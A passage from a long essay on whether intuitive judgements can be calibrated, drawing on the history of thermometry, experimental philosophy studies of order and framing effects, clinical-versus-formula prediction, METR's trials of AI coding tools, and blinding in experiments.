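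Brian Weatherson had already offered a reason for treating perception differently from intuition. Perception divides into natural kinds, such as sight and touch, and people can use each to check the others, whereas intuition does not seem to divide in this way. For example, someone who doubts that a stick in water is bent can run a hand along it. Irikefe replies that touch is uncalibrated too, so using it to check sight would be like using an uncalibrated mercury thermometer to calibrate a platinum one.

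This reply shows that the senses fail Cummins's third condition, but checking one sense against another can still be useful. Suppose two untested instruments work on different principles and each could give any of ten readings. If both gave random readings, they would agree about one time in ten. If they agree 95 times in a hundred, something they have in common almost certainly explains the agreement, and the thing they are both pointed at is an obvious candidate. So Weatherson has identified an advantage of perception, even though no sense is certified before the others.

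### When a circular defence is acceptable

All these checks are still circular, because they use perception to test perception. A critic might answer that practical failures provide an independent check, since people who misperceive walk into walls and rockets built on bad theories don't fly. Irikefe responds that we learn about these failures through perception too. He quotes Philip Kitcher, who holds that nobody can show perception to be reliable without taking for granted much of what perception has taught us.

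Even if circularity of this kind is unavoidable, it doesn't follow that any source can be defended by using it. Roxanne's procedure would have confirmed her petrol gauge however bad it was. By contrast, the patient can misread the chart, and someone can feel a bend that they didn't see. Because circular tests of this sort can expose errors, a source that passes one gains some support, but only limited support, since sight and touch could in principle be wrong together.

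Intuition can fail tests of this kind too. For example, it seems obvious that for every property there is a set of the things that have it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from this principle, using steps of logic that also seemed obvious. Mathematicians gave up the principle, using some intuitions to correct another. As Talbot notes, George Bealer and Laurence BonJour have tried to defend the accuracy of intuition a priori, without appealing to experience. Such a defence will probably use intuition somewhere, but that alone should not disqualify it if its intuitions could have turned out to conflict.

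Intuitions rarely contradict one another, and a consistent set of them can still be false. A person whose moral intuitions all favoured her own family might never contradict herself. To find her error, she would need to compare her intuitions with something other than each other.

### Thermometers without a standard

Scientists once had to calibrate thermometers when nobody had an accurate one. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how they tested their instruments without circular reasoning.

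A mercury thermometer shows only the height of a column. To convert height into temperature, its maker has to assume something about how mercury expands, for instance that every degree adds the same height. To test that assumption by plotting height against temperature, he would already need to know the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. The choice of liquid also greatly affects the reading. NYU lecture notes on Chang's book compare mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all agree at 0°C and 100°C. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one 26°C.

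The fixed points were also hard to establish. According to further notes from NYU, pure water could reach 112.2°C at normal atmospheric pressure before boiling, and investigators had to decide which of several kinds of bubbling and evaporation to count as boiling.

Thermometry progressed through a series of corrections. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, summarises the early stages. People started from their own sensations of heat and noticed that fluids expand roughly as things feel hotter. They used this to build thermoscopes, instruments that show which of two things is hotter without giving a number. They then trusted the thermoscope over the sensations that had suggested it. For example, caves feel warmer in winter than in summer, but a thermoscope shows the opposite. Thermometers with numbered scales came next. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in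 which each stage of knowledge builds and improves on the one before.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He checked whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied details that should not matter. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) reports that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities stayed within about 0.3°C of each other. Since one object can't have two temperatures at once, at least some of the mercury thermometers had to be wrong. The air thermometers passed the test, but they might still all have been wrong by the same amount.

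Comparing different types of instrument reduces that worry. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which uses the electric current across a junction of two metals, and got −40.5°C. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of this, according to NYU. Pouillet also used the expansion of air, and Chang describes his methods as a "consistent ring". *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* reports that James Joule and William Thomson later found that Regnault's air thermometers agreed in practice with a scale based on thermodynamic theory.

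Chang doesn't think this history shows scientists getting closer to the truth about temperature. They were improving their measurements by standards such as consistency and precision, but they could never compare the results directly with nature. Isaac thinks agreement between methods with different assumptions shows more than improvement by these standards. His main example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a standard quantity of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron using oil drops and calculated the number from that. Perrin used Brownian motion as evidence, while Millikan treated it only as a source of noise, yet they reached similar values. If the assumptions behind each method had produced its result, this agreement would be a remarkable coincidence. Isaac's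 argument is persuasive, at least where the methods are independent.

Either way, Cummins's third condition is too strict, because scientists improved thermometers by comparing them with other imperfect instruments. A philosopher can follow Regnault by presenting the same case in a different order or wording, as experimenters have done, and checking whether the verdict changes. Similarly, the developer can swap the company names on the two answers Ruth compares. If she prefers whichever answer has the admired name, at least one of her verdicts is wrong, and the developer can know this without knowing which answer is better.

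Pouillet's method is harder to copy because he had instruments that depended on different physical effects. A philosopher can ask other people for their intuitions, but those may come from the same source as her own.

### How linguists check their intuitions

Linguists also use intuitions as evidence, mostly intuitions about whether a sentence is acceptable, but they can compare these with other evidence. *Linguistic Intuition and Calibration* (Maynes 2012) describes a study by William Labov of English speakers in Philadelphia. Some people there use "anymore" without a negative, as in "John is smoking a lot anymore". Twelve of the speakers who used this construction said they had never heard it, or did not recognise it as English. One woman rejected it and then used it during the interview. Labov could tell that her intuition about her own speech was wrong because he had heard her use the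 construction.

In another experiment that Maynes reports, Runner, Sussman and Tanenhaus gave people three dolls and told them, for example, to have Joe touch Harry's picture of himself. On the dominant view among linguists, "himself" can refer only to Harry here, so everyone should have used the Joe doll to touch the picture of Harry. Just over 30% of the time, people did something else, such as taking "himself" to mean Joe. The task showed how people understood the sentence without requiring them to judge its grammar.

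Neither check required a complete theory of English grammar, so Cummins's dilemma fails for intuitions about language. The checks were possible because a speaker's intuition concerns her own language, which she also reveals when she talks and follows instructions. There is no comparable evidence for most philosophical intuitions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody uses their senses to find out whether a person in an imagined case has knowledge or acts rightly. If, as Goldman has suggested, philosophers should often aim only to describe how people think about such things, the linguists' methods could help them. But recording what people say and do about surgeons can't settle whether the surgeon's act is wrong.

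### Extrapolative calibration

*Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues, 2012) identifies a gap in Cummins's argument, which assumes that the answers used for calibration must cover the whole subject. Many instruments can be calibrated with correct answers for only part of it, a "partial certified basis", and a theory of how the instrument works that gives reason to trust it on the rest. The paper calls this extrapolative calibration. Galileo's supporters could answer Horky in this way. They had checked the telescope against towers, and an account of how lenses bend light could give them reason to expect it to work on the moon as well. Because the certified part is incomplete, users can still learn something new from the calibrated instrument.

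The theory matters more than it may seem. Suppose a judge is right in 95 of 100 everyday yes-or-no cases. On unfamiliar cases, she will do equally well if she uses the same ability, but otherwise she will only be guessing. If *p* is the probability that she uses the same ability, her expected accuracy on unfamiliar cases is

0.95*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

This comes to 86% if *p* is 0.8, but only 59% if *p* is 0.2. Testing her on another thousand everyday cases would barely change either figure, because nearly all the uncertainty is about *p*.

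Weinberg and colleagues considered five kinds of intuition as the certified part: ordinary intuitions, those everyone shares, those people reach after reflection, those of experts, and those that are especially clear or forceful. They thought each kind lacked one of the two requirements. People have good reason to trust ordinary intuitions, such as the judgement that a neighbour knows her own address, but Weinberg and colleagues saw no theory, even a rough common-sense one, that would justify extending this trust to most of the cases philosophers discuss. For expert intuitions, the idea that training improves judgement would apply to philosophical cases if it is true, but nobody had a set of expert verdicts already certified as correct. They said the same of reflective and forceful intuitions.

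So they accepted that philosophical intuition could be calibrated in principle, and might be in future, but thought that philosophers had no good way to do it yet. This conclusion is more moderate than Cummins's, and it gives philosophers something specific to look for. The same two requirements apply to correcting AI ratings from a reference sample.

### Irikefe's appeal to realistic cases

Irikefe thinks the missing theory already exists. Several philosophers hold that people judge imagined cases with the same abilities they use in everyday life. Timothy Williamson thinks people use their ability to imagine what would happen if things were different. He adds that humans did not evolve to do philosophy, so it would be odd if they had a special faculty for it. Jennifer Nagel compares recognising that someone in a story lacks knowledge to seeing that a friend looks sad. Irikefe proposes a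 skill, learned from other people, in telling what counts as a reason for or against a judgement. If any of them is right, people can extend their trust in ordinary intuitions to philosophical ones.

Irikefe extends this trust only to cases that could easily happen in the world as it is, even if they are improbable, like winning a lottery. In one of his examples, Paul Jones rings a hospital, learns that it has a patient named Mary Jones, and concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is another woman with the same name, but his wife has had a heart attack on her way home and is in a different hospital. Most people say Paul doesn't know that his wife is in hospital, although he believes it, has good evidence and is right. Irikefe excludes cases of people who split in two or travel by teleporter. Ruth's double, whose whole life is a demon's deception, would presumably be excluded too,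 so this calibration wouldn't support philosophers who use her against reliabilism.

Avner Baz denies that everyday and philosophical judgements are continuous. Someone who tells a colleague that the plumber knows about the leak is responsible for the consequences if the plumber doesn't know, and will learn of the mistake. A philosopher who misjudges the case of Paul Jones risks only disagreeing with other philosophers. Irikefe replies that real consequences don't always make people more accurate. In a survey of almost 700 American adults by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks, 15% of Trump voters said that a photograph of his half-empty inauguration showed more people than one of Obama's crowded inauguration, compared with 3% of non-voters. The survey supports Irikefe's point, but it also illustrates the advantage that Baz claims for everyday judgements, since anyone can check the photographs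 and see which answer was wrong.

Irikefe also cites a study by Guy Kahane and colleagues in which people judged moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a stranger off a footbridge to save several others. The same people rated business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses by about $3,000 a year. Those who approved of sacrificing one person tended to be more lenient about the misconduct, with a correlation of 0.25. Irikefe takes this as evidence of continuity between the two settings, but it is weak evidence. At that correlation, one set of answers accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, and both sets came from questionnaires. Even a strong correlation could mean that people make the same mistakes in both settings.

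Even if everyday and philosophical judgements use the same ability, it may be less accurate in some realistic cases than in others. People use the same eyesight to cross the road and to compare the two lines with arrowheads in the Müller-Lyer illusion, yet they misjudge the lines' lengths. Irikefe accepts that a case's realism is only a rough sign that judgements about it will be accurate, and he leaves the final decision to experiments. Greve (2018), in *Skill and Scepticism*, argues that a person can judge reliably even when appearances remain misleading, if she has learned which ones to distrust. A viewer who knows about the illusion can measure the lines. To learn the same skill with philosophical cases, she would need some way of finding out which intuitions had misled her.

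The experiments on which Irikefe relies mostly measure agreement. One study presented the story about Paul Jones in 23 countries and 17 languages, and between about 70% and 90% of people denied that he had knowledge. In another, Izumi and colleagues tested whether ambiguous nouns in the Japanese version of Saul Kripke's case about names had contributed to an apparent difference between East Asian and Western answers. In Kripke's case, a speaker knows Gödel only as the man who proved a famous theorem, but another man actually proved it. Participants are asked which man she means by "Gödel". With the ambiguous wording, 30.6% said that she means the man named Gödel, and with clearer wording, 50% did. The clearer wording removed a source of error, much as one might correct a thermometer for the effect of its glass, but the participants were still evenly divided, so half of them must be wrong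 if the question has a single correct answer.

People agree much more about the Paul Jones story, but it also shows what is missing from the certified basis. Everyday experience teaches people whether those who claim to know something turn out to be right. It rarely teaches them whether someone who was right by luck had knowledge, because the difference usually has no practical consequences. Paul's wife is in hospital whether or not his true belief counts as knowledge. Philosophers invented cases like his to separate knowledge from justified true belief, which usually go together. A good record on ordinary cases is therefore weak evidence that people are right about Paul, even if they use the same ability to judge both. Irikefe has given a reason to take verdicts on realistic cases more seriously than verdicts on demons and teleporters, but he has not shown how often the verdicts on realistic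 cases are true.

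## How biased are intuitive judgements, and does expertise help?

Nobody has a list of correct answers about Paul Jones or the surgeon, so experimenters can seldom count how many people judge such cases wrongly. Instead, they have followed Regnault and checked whether verdicts shift with things that should make no difference, such as the order of two stories or the country a person comes from. They mostly tested students and passers-by at first, and professional philosophers later. Some of the most famous results disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiments with more people, but others have held up even among specialists.

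### Differences between groups

In 2001 Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students in the United States a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob believes that Jill drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" that Jill drives an American car or "only believes" it. Most philosophers say that he only believes it. Of the 66 students with a Western background, 26% chose "really knows", compared with 57% of the 23 students with an East Asian background.

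*How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* sets out an argument that many experimental philosophers have based on such results. They claim that intuitions vary with factors irrelevant to the truth, such as where a person's family comes from. A source that varies in this way is unreliable, and an unreliable source cannot justify belief in a philosophical theory. Philosophers would therefore have to abandon or radically revise the practice of testing theories against imagined cases.

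The evidence for cultural differences turned out to be weak. With only 23 people in the smaller group, each student's answer moved that group's result by more than four percentage points. *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations* (Knobe 2021) cites several later studies that found much the same verdicts on such cases across cultures. Researchers did replicate one of the 2001 results, a difference between American and Indian answers about whether a man looking at a zebra in a zoo knows that it is a zebra.

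Knobe also describes a test of 14 cases in which philosophers had suspected a difference between men and women. Adleberg and colleagues found a difference in only one. Knobe had expected much larger differences between groups and says he cannot explain why they are so small.

### The Truetemp case

Order effects would be more troubling than cultural differences, because they would mean that one person could give different verdicts on the same case depending on what she had just read. The best-known example concerns a case similar to Truenorth. In Keith Lehrer's 1990 story, a surgeon implants a device in Mr Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp does not know about the device and never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer thought it clear that Truetemp does not know this. If he was right,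 a reliable process is not enough for knowledge.

Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested a simpler version of the story in 2008, with a falling rock in place of the surgeon and device. The rock "rewires" a man's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he is unaware of the change. Participants rated how far they agreed that the man knows the temperature, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.8 when they read this story first. It was 2.4 when they had just read about a chemistry professor who clearly knows that two disinfectants make a poisonous gas, and 3.2 when they had just read about a man who merely has a feeling that a coin will land heads. Participants apparently judged the man with the rewired brain by contrast with the person in the previous story. Swain and colleagues noted that Lehrer had discussed clear examples of knowledge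 just before introducing Truetemp, so he might have swayed his readers unintentionally.

Knobe points out that the original statistics were weak. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the order of the stories had no effect, and psychologists usually count anything below 0.05 as a finding. The three p-values here were 0.048, 0.043 and 0.054. Results this close to the threshold often fail to replicate. Adrian Ziółkowski repeated the experiment three times, once in Polish, without reproducing the effect (*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, 2019). A later replication with 1,626 people found averages of 3.61 for the story alone, 3.47 after the professor and 3.53 after the gambler.

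Some evidence does point to an order effect. When researchers asked 740 people for a plain yes or no, 39% of those who read only the temperature story said that the man knew, against 57% of those who read about the gambler first. But a further test with Lehrer's own wording gave 61% for the story alone and 68% after the gambler, a difference that could be due to chance. Order may therefore matter for one wording and one way of answering, but there is little reason to think it generally determines what people say about Truetemp.

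The order of Lehrer's examples probably did not mislead his readers. But 61% of people who read nearly his exact words, with no other story beforehand, said that Truetemp does know, while Lehrer thought it was clear that Truetemp does not. Their answers were also fairly stable.

### The expertise defence

Lehrer could reply that these people had no training in philosophy. Timothy Williamson, Michael Devitt and Kirk Ludwig have given this kind of answer, known as the expertise defence. They argue that philosophers have learned to attend to the relevant details of a case and to apply concepts carefully, so surveys of untrained people reveal little about the intuitions that philosophers use. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that the defence works only if philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and are less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors.

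Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested the second requirement in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* by varying the order in which they presented several kinds of moral puzzle. Some pairs of puzzles contrasted harming someone with failing to help. In others, the same conduct, such as drunk driving, either killed somebody or did no damage. Philosophers' answers shifted with the order about as much as those of two comparison groups.

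A defender could still say that most of these philosophers were not experts on the puzzles, or that they had answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, therefore ran a test more favourable to expertise. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Every participant read a story called Switch, in which someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one. Each also read either Push, in which the rescuer pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which he uses a lever to drop a person in front of it. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

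Order affected the ratings of Switch more than those of any other story. Switch's average rating was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, as if people who had just condemned the pushing felt they had to be stricter about the switch. The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating rose from 24% when Switch came first to 45% when it came second. Ratings of Push changed little, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

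Philosophers' ratings did not shift detectably less than anyone else's. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave their two stories the same rating when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could easily be due to chance, since this comparison included only 99 of them, but it does not support the defence. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about these puzzles did not resist the order effect any better.

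Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others and were less likely to rate the two stories equally (39% against 54%). Reflection therefore changed some verdicts, but it did not reduce the influence of order. Knobe reports that Markus Kneer and colleagues tried four ways of making people more reflective, including payment and a request for reasons, on four other philosophical cases, and that none of these methods changed the verdicts.

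The largest effect came from wording. In one story, a disease will kill 800 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the outcomes were described as people "saved", and 79% chose it when the same outcomes were described as people who would "die". Among the other participants, the figures were 43% and 83%. Psychologists call this effect framing, and it was no smaller among philosophers who claimed to be experts on it.

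David Mandel has suggested that people may be answering sensibly. If "200 will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 will die" means at least 600, the safe programme really is better under the first description. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whether a story comes first or second. But when participants read a second story with the opposite wording, their answers moved towards those given to the first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman add that experts on framing would know that the numbers were meant to be exact. Both replies are good, though the two accept that some other reading could make the answers rational.

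They also failed to replicate one of their own earlier findings. In 2012, the order of the stories affected whether philosophers later accepted the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Acceptance was 62% after one order and 46% after the other, but in 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%. So even if philosophers' verdicts on particular cases are unstable, the principles they defend in print may not be.

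Other tests of expertise gave mixed results. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves rather than watching someone else do it. The effect was about as large in philosophers as in other people, but it ran in a different direction. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), reported that personality predicted verdicts even among people with verifiable expertise on free will. But Knobe cites a later, broader survey by Yaden and Anderson, in which personality predicted almost none of professional philosophers' views.

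The expertise defence has therefore failed the best available test for moral puzzles about runaway vehicles and risky rescues. Philosophers might still be more accurate than other people while being just as easy to sway, but nobody has the correct answers needed to check this.

### How many verdicts are wrong?

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), Edouard Machery concluded that philosophers should suspend judgement about most of the cases they discuss. He argued that error is likely because the cases describe unusual situations, separate things that normally go together, and contain vivid details irrelevant to the question. He used the experiments on culture, order and wording as evidence that people's verdicts are in fact unreliable.

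The experiments support so broad a conclusion only if irrelevant factors change enough verdicts. Joanna Demaree-Cotton argued in 2016 that researchers had paid too much attention to whether a shift was detectable. With enough participants, researchers can detect a shift that affects one person in fifty. She reanalysed studies of framing in moral judgement and estimated that the framing left about 80% of intuitions unchanged. On her view, people who learn of a framing effect should usually become a little less confident in their verdicts, but they still have some justification for them.

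A simple calculation supports her. Suppose half the participants see each of two versions of a case, the right answer is the same for both, and the share answering "yes" differs by *d* percentage points. At best, everyone is right about one version and 100 − *d* per cent are right about the other, so *d*/2 per cent of all the verdicts are wrong. A 20-point order effect is therefore compatible with 90% accuracy.

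But the difference between two averages can also hide changes. If ten people would switch from "yes" to "no" when the order changed, and ten others would switch from "no" to "yes", the averages would stay the same even though twenty people had changed their answers. Most of these experiments show each person only one version of a case, so *d* gives only a minimum for the share of people who would have answered differently. Estimates based on such experiments, including Demaree-Cotton's, may therefore be too optimistic.

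The philosophers' answers to the disease story differed by 47 points between the two wordings, so at least 47% of them would have chosen differently had they read the other wording. If the gamble is the right choice, 21% were wrong under one wording and 68% under the other, an average of about 45%. If the safe programme is right, the average error rate is about 56%. One could reply that neither choice is wrong, because each programme saves 200 people on average, but then the philosophers who felt that one programme was clearly better were mistaken.

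Machery could reply to Demaree-Cotton that small influences add up, and he has argued something similar. If five independent factors each changed 5% of verdicts, only about 77% (0.95⁵) would be unaffected. But several of the factors on the 2017 list have since proved to have little or no effect. Much of the evidence concerned disgust. In one study, 57 people drank something sweet, neutral or bitter, and those given the bitter drink condemned other people's conduct much more harshly. Knobe reports that a repeat with 1,137 people found no such effect. Landy and Goodwin combined 51 studies of disgust and moral judgement, and the small overall effect disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

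Knobe concludes that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable, both across demographic groups and when experimenters change the surroundings. He accepts that the order in which trolley cases are presented affects people's judgements about them, but says this happens only in specific kinds of case. He treats framing as a separate problem of inconsistency, because the two groups in a framing experiment read different words.

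His evidence is strong, but as he insists, it shows that intuitions are stable, not that they are true. In one of his examples, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues described a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens, and asked people in many countries whether anyone there could have free will. Overall, 47% said yes and 53% said no, and the results did not differ significantly between regions. So at least 47% of the participants were wrong, whichever answer is right. Although these answers were stable across cultures, that minimum is slightly worse than the 45% for philosophers reading the disease story, whose answers depended on a single word. Stability would be reassuring if people also agreed, but even then they might all be wrong.

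Machery's advice to suspend judgement about most cases therefore goes further than the experiments justify. They give a philosopher good reason to distrust a verdict on Switch that she reached just after reading Push, but hardly any reason to distrust her verdict on Bob and the Pontiac. *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* recommends narrower conclusions like these, on the grounds that "intuition" probably covers several mental processes with different weaknesses. The experiments still don't give the philosopher positive evidence that her verdict on Bob is correct.

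### When experience produces skill

Experience clearly improves some intuitions, such as those of the neonatal nurses. Kahneman and Klein's explanation of the nurses' success also suggests why years of philosophical training did so little to reduce the effects of order and wording. Klein admired the hunches of firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting confident mistakes, but the two psychologists agreed that the way to assess a hunch is to look at the setting where the person learned it, and that this setting must meet two conditions.

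The environment must first be regular enough, with stable connections between the cues a person can observe and what happens afterwards. Chance may still play a large part. A good poker player often loses a hand, but she can learn which plays raise the probability of winning. Kahneman and Klein thought that the long-term political future and the prices of individual shares had almost no such regularity. If so, no amount of practice would help a forecaster predict them.

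The person must also be able to learn the connections, which takes long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who may never hear about a tumour they missed. Even if the images contain regular signs of disease, a radiologist could study thousands of them without finding out which signs she was misreading.

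The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a setting kind if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. One of his examples is an early twentieth-century doctor who was famous for recognising typhoid before any symptoms appeared. The doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted who would fall ill. His predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them the disease. He got regular, prompt feedback, but it was misleading and only led him to trust his diagnoses.

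Experience can meet these conditions for one part of a job but not for another. A psychotherapist sees at once whether a remark has upset her patient, so she may become good at predicting such reactions, but she learns much less about how the patient is doing five years later. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who are skilled at one task can feel just as confident when they move to a related task in which they have no skill.

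Philosophers get feedback on their arguments, since a colleague can show that a conclusion does not follow, but the feedback on their verdicts about cases is mostly whether other philosophers agree. A student who says that Truetemp knows the temperature may find that her teacher and the textbook disagree, and learn to say that he doesn't. Such feedback would make trained philosophers' verdicts more uniform, whether or not the textbook was right. It would not teach them how the order of cases affects their verdicts, because nobody normally shows them the same pair in both orders. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training based on feedback might reduce bias where reflection and general education did not.

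### Clinicians against formulas

In many professions, researchers can check hunches against what later happens. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) collected about 20 studies that did this, on questions such as whether a student would do well at college or a prisoner would offend again after release. The studies compared clinical prediction, in which a professional forms an overall judgement from the information, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines the information, for instance by adding points for each previous offence. The rule was often very simple, but it did as well as the professionals or better in nearly every study.

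William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, combined 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about human health and behaviour with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. More experienced clinicians did no better against the formulas. Clinicians also did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which suggests that a vivid impression can lead a judge to neglect duller but better evidence.

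The formulas succeed partly because they have no noise. A formula always gives the same prediction from the same facts, whereas a clinician may not. A formula can also use a weak connection that a person would need thousands of cases to notice, and give it the same weight every time. It can still be biased, for example if its designer fitted it to one hospital's records and then used it at another with different patients.

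Meehl thought that people should sometimes overrule a formula. His example was a rule that predicts with 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the rule. But exceptions have to be this clear. Clinicians who overrule a formula whenever a case feels special bring back the errors it was meant to prevent.

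The comparisons are evidence against unaided judgement only for tasks like these, in which the professional and the formula predict the same thing from much the same facts. Somebody still has to notice the facts, as the neonatal nurses did. A formula's designer also needs past cases with known outcomes to decide how much weight to give each fact. Like extrapolative calibration, the method therefore cannot be used where nobody has established any correct answers.

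People do not always become less confident in their judgements when they learn that those judgements are inaccurate. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman watched groups of soldiers tackle an obstacle course and predicted which would make good officers. Reports from the officer school later showed that the predictions were almost worthless. Kahneman recalled that he and his colleagues accepted this as a general fact but still felt sure about each new candidate.

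### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Software developers get good feedback on most aspects of their work, because a program with a mistake often fails within seconds. They get much less feedback on whether a tool makes them faster, because a developer who finishes a task with an AI assistant never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this judgement in the first half of 2025. According to the summary in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI tools, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers predicted beforehand that the tools would cut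 their time by 24%, and estimated afterwards that the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

A task that needed 100 minutes without AI would therefore have taken about 119 minutes with it, while the developers' own estimate implied 80. The size of the slowdown was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But every value in that interval is a slowdown, and the developers estimated a speedup, so the evidence that they misjudged the direction is stronger than the evidence about how much the tools slowed them. They made this mistake despite their experience with the projects. They may have been judging how hard the work felt instead of how long it took, or their hopes for the tools may have affected their memories, much as expectations can affect a rating of an AI answer.

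METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates from more than 800 tasks that AI reduced the original developers' time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. The estimated reduction for the new developers was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that the tools saved time.

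METR does not trust these figures, because the developers' beliefs about AI had begun to affect which tasks it could measure. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

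Holding back tasks can make AI appear to save less time than it does. In an invented example, 100 tasks would each take 10 hours by hand. AI makes no difference to 60 of them and halves the time for the other 40, so the average falls from 10 hours to 8, a saving of 20%. If developers hold back half of the 40, the trial contains 60 tasks that take 10 hours with AI and 20 that take 5. The average is now 8.75 hours, and the saving appears to be only 12.5%. This error occurs even though the randomisation worked perfectly, because the tasks in the trial are no longer typical.

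For this reason METR thinks its new estimates probably understate the benefit. It thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The original result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of later tools, but it is still good evidence that experienced people can misjudge their own speed, because METR had timed the work that the developers' 2025 estimates were about. The developers who later reported very large gains may be right, but METR did not time the tasks they held back, and it warns that such reports can be unreliable.

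METR might improve the design by paying more for a shorter, more intensive trial, or by choosing the tasks itself so that developers cannot withhold the ones that suit AI best. It has also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. That would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but people who refuse to work without AI would be even less willing to join.

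## What does blinding correct, and how much does it change results?

The developers in METR's study always knew whether they were using AI, so their hopes for the tools could affect their estimates. Doctors testing a pill can avoid this problem by giving some patients an identical-looking dummy pill and not letting anyone involved know who got which. This method, called blinding, is probably the best-known control on human judgement in science. Researchers have measured how much difference it makes, but their findings conflict.

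### How blinding works

A judge's score depends on the thing judged, on cues that have nothing to do with its merit, and on noise. A simple model of Ruth's scores for the chatbots' answers is

score = quality + *b* × *c* + noise.

Here *c* is 1 if the screen shows the admired company's name beside the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the number of points the name adds. Removing the names makes *c* zero for both answers. Ruth admires the company as much as before, so *b* has not changed, but it no longer affects her scores. The noise and the effect of any other cue remain.

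Blinding also doesn't give Ruth any skill she lacked. In the earlier example, out of every hundred comparisons she chose the admired company's answer, A, 85 times because of the names, chose B 5 times through carelessness, and judged the other 10 correctly. Suppose the names are removed and she picks at random in those 85 cases. If A is better in half of all comparisons, she will be right 55% of the time, as before. But A's share of the wins falls from 90% to 47.5%, because the name no longer gives it an advantage. The new figure is still a poor measure of quality, since it would rise only to 50.5% if A were better in 80% of comparisons.

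### N-rays and Clever Hans

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. They supposedly made a faint spark or a phosphorescent screen slightly brighter. He judged the change by eye in a dark room. Many scientists reported seeing the effect too, but others tried and saw nothing.

The American physicist Robert W. Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. Blondlot was using an aluminium prism to spread the rays into a spectrum and locating the places where a phosphorescent strip grew brighter. Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark, but the bright places were still reported in exactly the same positions. In another test, Wood asked the observers to tell from the screen when he was blocking the rays with his hand, and their answers bore no relation to when he was blocking them.

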